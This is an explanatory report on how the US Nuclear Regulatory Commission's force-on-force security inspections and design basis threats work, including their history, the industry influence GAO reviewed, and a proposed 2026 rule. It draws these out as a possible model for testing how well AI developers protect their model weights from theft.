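# Force-on-force inspections at US nuclear plants as a precedent for testing the security of AI model weights

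## What is a force-on-force inspection, and why compare it with AI security?

A force-on-force inspection tests how well a nuclear site can defend itself against an armed attack. Mock attackers assault the site with simulated weapons, the site's guards try to stop them, and government inspectors judge the outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. It has run force-on-force inspections at commercial power plants since 1991 and now holds one at each plant every three years, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* (2024).

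Regulators run these inspections because security is very hard to judge from outside. A plant's owner can show an inspector fences, staffing rosters and a written plan, which establish that the measures exist but not that they would stop a capable attacker. Many other hazards can be judged by their accident record, but commando raids on nuclear plants are so rare that a clean record is almost no evidence of good security, since a weakly defended plant would have one too. The public sees even less than inspectors do, because US law keeps the details of plant security confidential.

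Companies that build advanced AI systems present the same difficulty. Their models are stored as very large files of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Several developers have published frameworks that describe how they will guard these files. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites one developer's promise of controls that would make its weights "extremely difficult" for criminals and other non-state groups, and eventually even states, to steal. The promise includes no number for checking whether the company has kept it, and the paper scores it at 0 per cent for measurable containment thresholds. Outside checks could fill the gap, but they remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A lack of reported thefts does not show that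 a laboratory's defences work, since it may never have faced a serious attempt or may have lost its weights without noticing.

Staging a supervised attack on a site's defences is one way to get evidence that paperwork and history cannot supply. The NRC's programme is unusual because it tests privately owned sites. The NRC wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last updated in 2020, that it knew of no other federal regulator that runs such exercises at private facilities, although the Departments of Energy and Defense both use the method.

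### The defender, the attacker and the target

The company licensed to run a nuclear plant, called the *licensee*, must provide the plant's protection itself. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the continuously updated online text of US federal regulations), sets out its duties. The licensee must keep at least ten armed responders inside the plant's protected area at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with their response. It must call the police when an attack begins and keep agreements with them about how fast they can come and what they can bring, but it must also have enough trained and equipped people of its own to stop the attack. A force-on-force inspection therefore tests a private guard force against something closer to a small military raid than to a burglary.

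Those guards exist to prevent *radiological sabotage*, which the eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* defines as a deliberate act against a plant, a nuclear shipment or a component of either that could directly or indirectly endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Blowing up cooling pumps so that the reactor core overheats is radiological sabotage, but climbing the fence to steal copper cable from a storage yard is not, even though it exposes a weakness in the plant's security.

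No guard force can defeat every conceivable attacker, so the NRC sets a *design basis threat* (DBT), which describes the attackers a licensee must be able to defeat. The public version, in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, covers well-trained people "willing to kill or be killed", who know which equipment to hit and may have help from an insider. They may carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water, attack from several directions at once, and combine the assault with a vehicle bomb. The DBT also includes a cyber attack. The public text doesn't give the number of attackers. Whatever the number is, the licensee has no duty under this rule to defeat a larger force, and a plant that passes its test has passed only against an attacker of the strength the NRC set.

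The defenders lose if the attackers destroy or block everything in a *target set*. This is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core, or drain the cooling water from the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel. Reactors have backups, so destroying one pump usually achieves little. In a simplified example, either of two pumps can cool the core, and if both fail, an operator can open a valve to let in water from a tank. The two pumps and the opening of the valve then form one target set. Attackers who destroy both pumps still fail if the operator can reach the valve and open it. A real plant can have many target sets. Each licensee has to identify its own, and has to consider cyber attacks when doing so.

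These definitions replace the question of whether a plant is secure, which has no clear answer, with one that people can test: can attackers of the stated strength disable any complete target set before the guards stop them?

### A battle and a checklist

In a *force-on-force exercise*, a *mock adversary force* plays the attackers. It tries to reach enough safety equipment to cause core or fuel damage, and simulates destroying it. The licensee's guards carry out their *protective strategy*, the plan for detecting, delaying and stopping an intruder. Electronic equipment simulates gunfire and explosives. A second full shift of guards stays out of the exercise and protects the plant with real weapons, in case a real attack comes the same day. The exercises are the main part of a longer inspection, in which the NRC's team first studies the site and designs attacks on its likely weak points. The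 NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation available "short of an actual attack".

Most security inspections are instead compliance inspections, which compare what a plant has with a list of what it must have. The federal rule contains many such requirements. For example, lighting in the outdoor security zones must reach 0.2 foot-candles at ground level (about two lux, a very dim light), unless the plant uses low-light technology. Guards must test every intrusion alarm at least once every seven days, and search equipment every day. Vital equipment must normally sit behind at least two physical barriers. An inspector can check each requirement with a light meter, a logbook and a floor plan, and two inspectors would reach the same answer.

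The same rule also requires the licensee to maintain, at all times, the capabilities to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" attackers up to the strength of the design basis threat. A plant can fail to do this even if every lamp works and every alarm has passed its weekly test. For example, its responders may need four minutes to reach positions that the attackers reach in three. An inspector who checks the parts one at a time is unlikely to find this kind of flaw, because it lies in how they work together. The rule therefore requires a licensee to *demonstrate* its ability whenever the NRC asks, and an exercise is the fullest demonstration available.

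Checklist-based compliance inspections cost much less than force-on-force exercises and are good at finding problems that exercises miss. An exercise samples one or two attacks on one or two days, with guards who know that the inspectors have come, so it can't reveal, for example, whether somebody tested the alarms in the months before. The NRC's mix of inspections reflects this. Of the 162 security inspections that it performed in 2025, 18 were force-on-force inspections, and the others examined matters such as access control, alarm equipment, training and cybersecurity. The agency drew on the distinction between the two kinds of inspection when it announced an overhaul of its inspections in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). It argued that inspectors should assess a plant's security as a whole instead of reviewing "a list of discrete requirements".

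Nearly all the public evidence about AI companies' security so far is of the checklist kind. It is often weaker than a nuclear plant's checklist, because the items are promises with no measurable requirement like the 0.2 foot-candle minimum for lighting.

### What a thief gets from model weights

An AI model's weights are the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers keep the weights on their own or rented servers and sell access to the model, so customers can send requests and receive answers without getting the weights themselves. A thief who had the weights and enough suitable computers could run the model without the developer's help or permission. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND described the weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work and said their theft would give an attacker a "nearly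 unrestrained ability to abuse them".

Part of the loss is commercial. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering to train, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a rival who steals it avoids that cost. If the rival is a foreign state, the theft could erase a technological lead that might be years long.

The danger to everyone else comes from the loss of safeguards. Many of a commercial model's protections run on the developer's servers, including filters that block harmful requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and the ability to cut off customers who abuse the service. A thief who runs the model on private machines escapes all of these. The model will still tend to refuse dangerous requests because it was trained to, but a thief can train that tendency away and then distribute the altered model widely. The developer of a stolen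 model is in much the same position as a company that has published its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly safeguards can work for published models. The harm depends on what the stolen model can do, and is much greater if it can give real help with cyber attacks or biological weapons than if it is a mediocre chatbot.

The theft of model weights is almost impossible to undo. A company can change a stolen password, and a bank can freeze an account, but no one can recall a file from machines they don't control. Every copy works as well as the original and can be copied again. If the company found and deleted one copy, it would still know little about how many others exist. The harm may shrink over time, as newer models overtake the stolen one or as defenders prepare for what it can do. Because the theft is so hard to undo, security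 depends almost entirely on preventing it or catching it while the file is still on its way out, which makes a test that finds weaknesses before a thief does appealing.

### The closer parallel: guarding bomb material

Sabotaging a reactor is only partly comparable to stealing model weights. A saboteur has to get in and break something, but doesn't need to get out again. The harm happens immediately, at the plant, and everybody knows about it.

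A small corner of the NRC's work comes nearer. Besides power plants, the agency oversees two fuel facilities: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. Both may hold material that could go into a nuclear weapon, which puts them in Category I, the NRC's class for material of "high strategic significance", as it explains in *Categories of special nuclear material*. The material in question is plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent in uranium-235. Category I begins at what the regulations call a formula quantity:

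grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

The threshold is five kilograms of uranium-235 in enriched uranium, or two kilograms of plutonium. One person could carry either amount.

The two facilities must therefore defend against a second design basis threat, the theft or diversion of a formula quantity, as well as radiological sabotage. The two threats describe the attackers and their weapons in almost word for word the same terms. Only the attackers' purpose differs, but that changes the defence. A thief has to leave with the material after reaching it, so the guards have another chance to stop the theft on the way out. Someone stealing weights must likewise get a very large file out of the building or across a network. In both cases the worst harm comes later and elsewhere, from whoever ends up with the material or the weights.

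The methods of theft also overlap. The regulations distinguish between force, stealth (a concealed attempt) and deceit (falsification that makes access look authorised). An intruder who logs in to an AI company's systems with an employee's stolen credentials is using deceit in this sense. The nuclear exercises are less useful here, though, because they centre on an armed assault, and someone stealing weights would probably try to avoid guards.

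The other weakness of the parallel is that an inventory check would not reveal stolen weights. Category I facilities run accounting programmes to verify that all of their material is where it should be, which can reveal missing uranium. Weights stay in place when someone copies them, so a laboratory has to notice the copying itself. A test of its defences would therefore have to give detection even more attention than the nuclear exercises do.

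There are only two fuel facilities, and the NRC withholds the details of their security violations, so they don't provide enough evidence for the comparison on their own. Most of the usable record comes from the reactors. In 2025, the NRC carried out 17 force-on-force inspections at power plants and one, with two exercises, at a fuel facility.

The NRC is scaling back its role in the programme that this report considers as a precedent for AI security. In April 2026 the agency's commissioners decided that it should stop running the exercises itself after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead observe a single exercise staged by each plant, as their secretary, Carrie Safford, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2026).

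## Who decides how strong an attacker a plant must defeat?

The mock attackers in a force-on-force exercise normally can't be stronger than the design basis threat. The commissioners who head the NRC set the limits of that threat by majority vote. Before voting, they get advice from the agency's threat analysts and hear from the industry that will have to pay for the defence.

The limits also matter outside the exercises, because plants design their security around them. The NRC revised the design basis threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the revision in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) and concluded that a plant's ability to withstand a real attack depends largely on how closely the attack resembles the design basis threat.

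### From intelligence reports to a vote

The NRC relies on the intelligence agencies for its intelligence. Its analysts read the agencies' reports and secure databases, looking for references to nuclear plants and for anything terrorists elsewhere have learned to do. They normally report to the commissioners twice a year and, when they see a need, recommend changes to the threat that plants must defend against.

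Intelligence about threats to nuclear plants is scarce, so the analysts mostly have to judge whether something that happened elsewhere could happen at an American reactor. In 1999 they began developing a screening process for this. They take one capability at a time, such as a type of weapon, and drop it if the design basis threat already includes it or if a foreign army would be more likely than a terrorist group to use it. For each remaining capability, they look at which groups have used it, how often, and whether it is sold on the open or black market. They also consider whether the attackers used it in a stable country or in a civil war, and whether their target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. A weapon that is common only in war zones therefore counts for less than one that terrorists have used in peaceful countries, where hiding a large operation is harder.

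Choosing the number of attackers takes a lot of judgement. The analysts chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They considered a larger number, but thought a bigger group would be more likely to get caught before it struck. Several cells had acted together on September 11, but the analysts concluded that several cells would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had no information contradicting the NRC's reading, though they stressed that the size of a future attack was uncertain.

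The analysts also exchange views with the Department of Energy, which has a design basis threat for its own nuclear sites, and the NRC asks other federal agencies, state governments and the industry for comments. The commissioners then receive the recommendations with a summary of the comments and the industry's cost estimates. In 2003, when one of the five seats was vacant, a change needed three of the four votes. The commissioners decide what plants must be ready for to give the public "adequate protection", rather than trying to describe the worst possible attack. That decision is a policy judgement as well as a forecast.

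The public sees only the outline in the eCFR. It allows for an insider who disables alarms or joins the fighting, but leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the vehicle bomb, the full list of weapons and the weight each attacker can carry. The NRC keeps the detailed version as *safeguards information*, a legal category for security details that are sensitive but not classified. Secrecy makes sense, since anyone who knew the limits could plan to exceed them. But outsiders can't tell how hard the test is or whether it has become easier, because "suitable weapons" in the public rule could describe a handful of people with rifles or a much larger force with heavier arms.

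### Two attacks and two revisions

Design basis threats have been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's answers to common questions. The original version for power plants did not include a vehicle bomb. The NRC added one after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York with a vehicle and an intruder drove onto the site of a nuclear plant, both in 1993.

The next revision came in April 2003, in response to September 11. It raised the number of attackers, lengthened the list of weapons and increased the maximum size of the vehicle bomb. The NRC imposed it through orders to existing licensees, who had until 29 October 2004 to put the new defences in place. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, estimated that plants spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004. By 2006, more than 25 years of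 threat reviews had produced two revisions, both prompted by major attacks on other targets.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required the NRC to revise the design basis threat through a formal rulemaking, with public comment, and to consider 12 factors. These included the events of September 11, suicide attacks, and an assault by several coordinated teams with a large number of people. The NRC had to consider the factors but could decide how to respond to them. The Act also required regular force-on-force inspections. The NRC issued its final rule in March 2007. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, the rule applied requirements similar to those in the 2003 orders to licensees generally. The decisions of 2003 therefore shaped the permanent rule.

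### What dropped out of the 2003 draft

GAO found the process "generally logical and well defined", and the commissioners accepted the number of attackers that the analysts recommended. The problems were in other parts of the draft, which the NRC sent out for comment in January 2003.

NEI objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, arguing that one so large was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some plants didn't have enough land to place barriers at a safe distance. The analysts then recommended the smaller size that NEI had proposed, explaining that terrorists had rarely used larger bombs. One commissioner wanted to keep the larger bomb and exempt the plants that lacked space. That would have addressed the complaint about land without lowering the standard for other plants, but the majority chose the smaller size.

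NEI also opposed requiring plants to defend against several weapons. It said one would make the bullet-resistant shielding at plants obsolete, and that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The analysts removed some of the weapons, on the grounds that attackers had seldom used them in comparable assaults. They kept one despite NEI's opposition, because terrorists had used it around the world since the 1970s.

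The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other, although the analysts had given strong reasons for including both. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also reduced the weight each attacker could carry. Three of them thought the heavier load needed more study, partly because it might slow the attackers down.

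The industry got only part of what it wanted on insider threats. NEI estimated that defending against an employee who joins the violence would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff. Despite the estimate, both the analysts and the commissioners kept this threat, but the commissioners added that a plant could reduce its likelihood through a programme of background checks, drug tests, psychological evaluations and annual reviews by supervisors.

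NRC officials denied that the analysts had made the changes because of the industry's objections, and attributed them to further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO noted that the analysts had made changes the industry recommended "even though the intelligence information had not changed". A good objection can change an analyst's mind without new intelligence, so this doesn't prove that they gave in to pressure. But the same people were assessing the threat and hearing about the cost of defending against it during the same months, so nobody outside could tell whether the cost had influenced their assessment. GAO therefore limited its criticism to the appearance of industry influence.

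GAO agreed that the commissioners should consider what a private guard force can reasonably defeat, but criticised them for never having written down how to decide this. The memorandum recording their decision gave no reason for excluding the two weapons. In his written comments, one commissioner called them typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third would have included both, and told GAO that he thought defence against one of them was affordable. Jim Wells, the GAO director responsible for the study, told Congress that the commissioners had "used differing criteria" (Wells 2006, *Nuclear Power*).

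GAO recommended that a separate NRC office handle the industry's comments, and that the commissioners write down the factors they consider and how they weigh them. Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, replied that the commission rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". He wrote that detailed criteria could restrict its judgement too much, and that its voting records already explained its decisions well enough. He defended consulting the industry while the analysis was still under way as a means of moving quickly after September 11. The NRC had since returned to its usual practice of having analysts finish their proposals before the industry comments on them.

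The NRC's change protects the analysts' first draft from lobbying. GAO still wanted a separate office, because threat assessment is continuous and the same analysts would keep meeting the industry between drafts. The lack of criteria seems the more serious flaw, because the new procedure doesn't address it. The NRC may remove a weapon from the list because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because stopping it costs too much. If the reason is cost, somebody else still has to deal with the danger. A regulator could make such dangers visible by keeping one list of what attackers can plausibly do and another of what the company must defeat, and by naming who is responsible for the threats that appear only on the first.

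### The "enemy of the United States"

The NRC's regulations do not require companies to defend their plants against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. This rule dates from 1967, before the first design basis threat and before Congress created the NRC in 1974. NRC officials told GAO that the rule was meant to address a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

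The principle is easy to defend in that case, since no electricity company could fight off a foreign state's armed forces, and national defence is the government's job. It is much harder to apply to terrorists. Al Qaeda was an enemy of the United States in the ordinary sense, yet the NRC didn't use the exclusion to excuse plants from defending against it. NEI instead argued that some of the weapons, and the larger vehicle bomb, indicated such an enemy. That reading turns the rule into a limit on how strong attackers can be, whoever they are, even though a terrorist group might have the same weapons. The commissioners asked the NRC's lawyers how to decide when an attack counts as an enemy's. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but GAO found no sign that the commissioners ever agreed on a definition.

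The broader claim that some weapons are too much for private guards also looks doubtful. The NRC's analysts dropped several weapons from the design basis threat for power plants but recommended some of them for the one covering facilities that hold material usable in a nuclear bomb. Those facilities must also provide their own protection, yet the NRC's detailed threat for them is more stringent than for power plants because the theft of bomb material could do more harm. What the NRC considers reasonable to ask of a company therefore depends on the potential harm as well as on what guards can do.

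Some attackers are too strong for any company to stop, and the government has to cover them. The commissioners told their staff to keep working with the Department of Homeland Security and other authorities on attacks stronger than the design basis threat. Force-on-force exercises can show that a plant does its part, but they don't directly test whether the police or any other outside agency is ready to do the rest. The problem is worse for AI laboratories, since foreign states are among the thieves they have most reason to worry about.

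### Attacks from the air

The same division of responsibility explains why the design basis threat leaves out attacks by aircraft. In 2003, the commissioners decided that defending against these was primarily the federal government's job, with help from state and local police. Private guards cannot intercept an airliner, and a company that fired missiles at one by mistake would cause a disaster. The NRC works with the Federal Aviation Administration on the threat and requires plants to take readily available measures to limit the consequences if an aircraft hits them.

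One argument for including aircraft is that the September 11 attackers used airliners as weapons, and their original plan had considered nuclear plants as targets. The NRC's analysts had recommended leaving out infiltration by air because they found little use of it against fixed sites. But that finding concerns attackers who arrive by air to fight on the ground, so it is little evidence about the risk of a deliberate crash. An owner could also defend against a crash without missiles, by putting physical shields around vulnerable buildings or keeping backup equipment far enough apart that one impact couldn't destroy all of it.

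The NRC's argument is convincing when applied to shooting down aircraft, but weaker when applied to protecting buildings, which is ordinary work for a plant's owner. The requirement to limit the consequences partly addresses this weakness. The 2007 rule did not add aircraft, even though Congress had told the NRC to consider the September 11 attacks. The current eCFR text mentions only land and water vehicles. A plant can therefore pass every force-on-force inspection without showing how it would handle an aircraft crash.

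### The proposed rule of June 2026

A regulator can also make the test easier by changing what counts as a defeat, without weakening the attacker. The NRC proposed such a change on 23 June 2026, as part of a large revision of its security rules. The revision carries out an executive order of May 2025 in which President Trump told the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks".

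Plants must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would instead require them to prevent any release of radioactive material, from any source, that exceeds radiation doses already used in the agency's licensing rules. Suppose attackers destroy a reactor's cooling and the core melts, but the building around it holds in most of the radiation. The guards would have failed under the current standard but succeeded under the proposed one, as long as the dose stayed below the limit.

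The proposal would also replace today's target sets with "achievable target sets" at plants that adopt the new standard. A set would count as achievable if it met three conditions:

- Attackers of the strength in the design basis threat could destroy or disable it.
- Once the attackers could no longer interfere, the plant still couldn't repair or contain the damage before the release exceeded the dose limit.
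- Its loss would irreversibly lead to a release above that limit.

If a company could show, without relying on guards, alarms or operators, that its reactor had no achievable target sets, most of the physical security rule would no longer apply to it. Parts of the rules on cybersecurity, employee access and protected information would still apply.

The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders and have each company work out how many it needs. A company could rely partly on the police or other outside forces, or entirely on them if the commissioners approved. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. They would still have to run at least one full exercise of their own each year, but each guard would need to take part only once every three years instead of annually. The proposal would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the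 physical security rules. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice, and that security rules should not aim for "zero risk".

The NRC argues that companies would still have to detect and stop attackers up to the strength of the design basis threat, but could choose better ways to do it. For example, modern sensors can outperform a person looking across a dimly lit yard, so requiring a fixed lighting level makes little sense. A dose standard would also suit new reactors that have no conventional core to damage. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC (2026) press release that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The agency expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings, with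 nearly all of the savings going to the industry.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, believes the savings are the proposal's real purpose. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, argues that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that would release more radioactive material than the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He also doubts that local police could replace trained guards, because police have other duties and might arrive late. UCS adds that the NRC recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which included the threat analysts when GAO studied them. The group welcomes one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection against theft of certain reactor fuels that could help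 terrorists build a bomb.

The NRC answers part of this objection by noting that existing plants would meet the new dose standard if they kept preventing core damage. But they wouldn't have to, since any of them could choose the dose standard instead. That standard is reasonable for a reactor that has no conventional core, but at an existing plant it would make exercises harder to judge. A referee can see whether the mock attackers reached the pumps, but nobody can observe the radiation dose from an imaginary release. The company itself would have to calculate how much radioactive material would escape and how far it would travel, and its assumptions could affect the result as much as the guards' performance.

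The proposal is not yet in force. The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026, and the NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), lists 23 November 2026 as the planned publication date for the final rule. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, more than five weeks after the 18 May date planned in the same schedule.

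## What happens during an inspection?

Through 2025, NRC inspectors visited a plant twice for each force-on-force inspection. They spent the first visit, called planning week, studying the site and designing the attacks. After a two-week gap, they returned for exercise week, when the mock adversary force carried out the attacks. An inspection normally included two exercises, down from three before about 2014. The NRC's staff considered two the best number. The agency's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argues that a single exercise may end quickly, test only one line of attack and give most of the guards little to do.

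The same paper puts the planned effort at 393 inspector hours per inspection, about ten weeks' work for one person. Spread over the three-year cycle, that is 131 hours a year, or 46 per cent of all the time the NRC expected to spend on security inspections at a plant. The figure covers only the inspectors' time. The company also has to find a second full shift of guards to protect the plant during the exercise, and it learns the dates in advance partly so that it can do this without too much overtime. According to Power Magazine, it must also arrange for people to control and monitor each exercise.

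### Planning the attack

The inspectors start work in their own offices before traveling to the site. When they arrive, the company briefs them on its protective strategy and they walk the site. *NRC Overview of Security Training Programs at Nuclear Power Reactor Sites*, by the NRC's Travis Leach, explains that the inspectors look for possible targets and routes, learn the plant's routines, and note places where an exercise would be hard to control.

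A walk around the site shows the inspectors where the equipment is. To work out which equipment an attacker would have to destroy to damage the reactor core, they use risk models, which trace how combinations of failures lead to damage. The spent fuel is simpler, and general knowledge of the plant is enough, according to a draft of the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process*, the manual chapter on grading exercises. The inspectors then compare the target sets with the guards' positions and choose the ones that look most exposed.

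The inspectors test their suspicions in tabletop drills, using a model of the plant to work through a series of attacks. An inspector might place the attackers at the north fence and ask who would notice them, which guards would move, where they would go and how long they would take. The drills also cover what the police and other outside agencies would do.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear security, teaches a simple version of the tabletop drill for research reactors. In its training slides, *TTX as a Tool for Scenario Development* (2025), one player commands the guards, another commands the attackers, and a moderator runs the session. The slides describe the result as a qualitative evaluation. A tabletop drill can reveal that nobody covers a particular door, but not whether a tired guard will hit a moving target in the dark. Players also tend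 to assume that people will go where the plan sends them.

The inspectors use these results to write the attack scenarios, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's elite units. According to the NRC, these members also give the mock adversary force technical advice, help to evaluate the guards, and independently assess how well the attackers performed. The last task matters because almost any plant would look secure against a clumsy attack.

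At the end of planning week, the scenarios go to the mock adversary force, which the industry supplies. Its members turn each one into a detailed "mission narrative", which the inspectors approve. The company then receives the narrative because it has to prepare the tables of events that the exercise's referees will follow, according to a 2026 NRC background paper for its commissioners.

Some of the company's own employees therefore know the plan of attack before it happens. In a 2013 blog post, the NRC called the target a "closely guarded secret" that only the attackers and the inspection team knew. The procedure in the 2026 paper requires more people to know the secret, so it works only if the employees who prepare the exercise tell the guards nothing.

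During the two-week gap, the attackers rehearse and the company prepares the simulations the exercise needs. The company can also object that part of a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail or goes beyond the design basis threat. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute can go to NRC managers. Companies need a way to challenge scenarios that exceed the design basis threat, but the same procedure gives them a chance to bargain for an easier test.

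According to the NRC's *Options and Recommendations for the Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2016), people outside the agency claimed that the attackers' tactics went beyond the design basis threat but gave no specific examples. An internal working group compared the tactics with intelligence on terrorist groups and found them consistent with both the design basis threat and those groups' tactics. In response to outside feedback, the agency later decided to lengthen the gap to three weeks, starting in 2027.

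### Running the exercise

Both sides fight with Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) gear. Each player's weapon fires a blank and a laser beam, and sensors on the opponent register a hit. Attackers who reach a pump simulate blowing it up, and the exercise continues as if the pump had stopped working.

The NRC gets the gear through an agreement with the Department of Energy, whose standard governs the gear's testing and calibration. The weapons have extra safety features that help prevent anyone from bringing a loaded gun into a mock battle. Common equipment also makes the results fairer, because a badly aligned laser could cause a good shot to register as a miss and change who wins.

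NEI once recommended that the exercises use the plants' own MILES gear. The NRC's staff found that the plants' equipment varied too much in safety and capability. NEI then told the agency that the industry would rather keep using the NRC's equipment than develop voluntary standards for its own.

*Controllers* act as referees. They mainly keep people safe and enforce the rules, which includes stopping the action when something becomes dangerous. They can affect the result as much as the fighters do. A long pause gives guards time to think, and a controller who stands in the wrong place can give away an ambush. The company being tested supplies the controllers, so the inspectors have to watch them as well as the battle.

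During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC let plants replace some exercise-day briefings with computer-based lessons beforehand. Leach writes that inspectors used the time saved to watch the attackers and controllers prepare, which made the inspectors more confident that both groups knew the plan.

After each exercise, the company critiques its own performance. The inspectors evaluate that critique too, because a company that misunderstands why it lost will probably fix the wrong thing. The NRC has also advised companies on how guards should move and identify targets, after seeing during exercises that guards risked shooting each other.

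### The four outcomes

In 2025 the inspectors classified each exercise as effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate. The simplified target set introduced earlier shows how these labels work. It consists of two pumps that cool the reactor core and a valve that an operator can open to let in water if both pumps fail.

| What happens in the exercise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The guards stop the attackers before they reach the pumps or the valve. | Effective |
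| The attackers destroy both pumps, but the guards stop them before they reach the valve. | Marginal |
| The attackers destroy both pumps and the valve. | Ineffective |
| A controller wrongly tells three guards that they are dead, and the attackers run through the gap. Nobody can tell who would have won. | Indeterminate |

A marginal result means that the attackers got part of a target set but not all of it, so the plant could still have prevented serious damage. The result would have been marginal whether the plant lost one pump or both. The NRC added criteria for marginal exercises to its grading rules in 2012 and dropped the category from the version that took effect in January 2026. Under the newer rules, the exercise in the second row would presumably count as effective, even though the attackers got everything in the target set except one valve.

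An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards win. In one 2014 exercise, a guard defeated the attackers from a position that the company had planned and practised but left out of its written protective strategy. The NRC's *Analysis of Indeterminate Exercise Outcomes* lists it as the only such result that year. Real attackers would have met the same guard, but the NRC judges a plant against the security plans it has approved and can't rely on a defence that those plans don't mention.

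More often, the referees controlled the exercise poorly. The analysis counts 34 indeterminate exercises from 2006 to 2018, and poor control was among the causes in every year with an indeterminate exercise except 2014. Other causes included long pauses and faulty simulation equipment. An indeterminate exercise produces too little evidence to show whether the company defended the plant well, so the company can't treat the result as a narrow win.

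### The arithmetic of an attack

The labels record what happened in one battle. To estimate how a plant would fare against many similar attacks, security engineers commonly use a method developed by Sandia that treats an attack as a race. The race starts when somebody detects the attack, because the guards can't respond until they know it has begun. The guards must then get into position before the attackers finish.

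Suppose a sensor at the fence detects the attackers, who still need 300 seconds to reach and destroy their target:

- 40 seconds to cross the yard
- 110 seconds to break through a door
- 150 seconds to reach the equipment and destroy it

The guards need 240 seconds to get into position. If the sensor detects the attackers with 300 seconds of work left, the guards have 60 seconds to spare. If the sensor misses them and a camera operator spots them as they start on the door, the attackers have 260 seconds of work left and the guards' margin falls to 20 seconds. If nobody notices until the door gives way, only 150 seconds remain and the guards arrive 90 seconds too late, however well they shoot.

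A barrier helps the guards only if the attackers reach it after they have been detected. If a wall takes a minute to climb but no one notices the climbers until they are over it, the guards gain no time. Moving the sensor to the outside of the wall would give the guards that extra minute to respond.

Arriving in time is only half of the task, since the guards must then win. The method calls these two steps interruption and neutralisation, and it multiplies their probabilities:

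effectiveness = chance of interruption × chance of neutralisation after interruption

Suppose the chance of interruption is 0.9. It is below 1 even though the guards normally have a minute to spare, because a sensor may fail, an operator may dismiss the alarm or a guard may be slow. If the guards win 85 per cent of the fights that they reach in time, the plant's effectiveness is:

0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765

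The plant would stop about 77 per cent of such attacks. Perfect sensors and faster guards could raise that only to 85 per cent, because the guards would still lose some fights. This figure is for one route only. An attacker who has studied the plant will choose the route where the figure is lowest, which is why the inspectors spend a week looking for weak points.

Companies can measure the timing fairly well. The drills they must hold at least every quarter include "timeline drills", which check whether guards can reach their positions as quickly as the strategy assumes. The chance of winning the fight is harder to measure, because it depends on surprise, cover and marksmanship under stress. Exercises provide some evidence, but each one yields a single result, so companies would need many of them to estimate that chance.

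Holding a second exercise helps only a little. If both were as hard as the attack in the example, and the first result didn't affect the second, the plant would win both 59 per cent of the time (0.765 × 0.765 = 0.585). A much better plant, with an effectiveness of 0.95, would still lose at least one about 10 per cent of the time. A pair of wins is weak evidence that a plant is secure. A loss can be more informative, because the inspectors can trace it to a particular door, delay or decision, which the company can then fix.

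### After a failure

When an exercise reveals a serious weakness, the inspectors stay at the plant until the company has put *compensatory measures* in place. These are temporary fixes, such as an extra armed guard at the door the attackers used. The company then works out a permanent fix, such as a stronger door or a new guard post, and the NRC reviews it.

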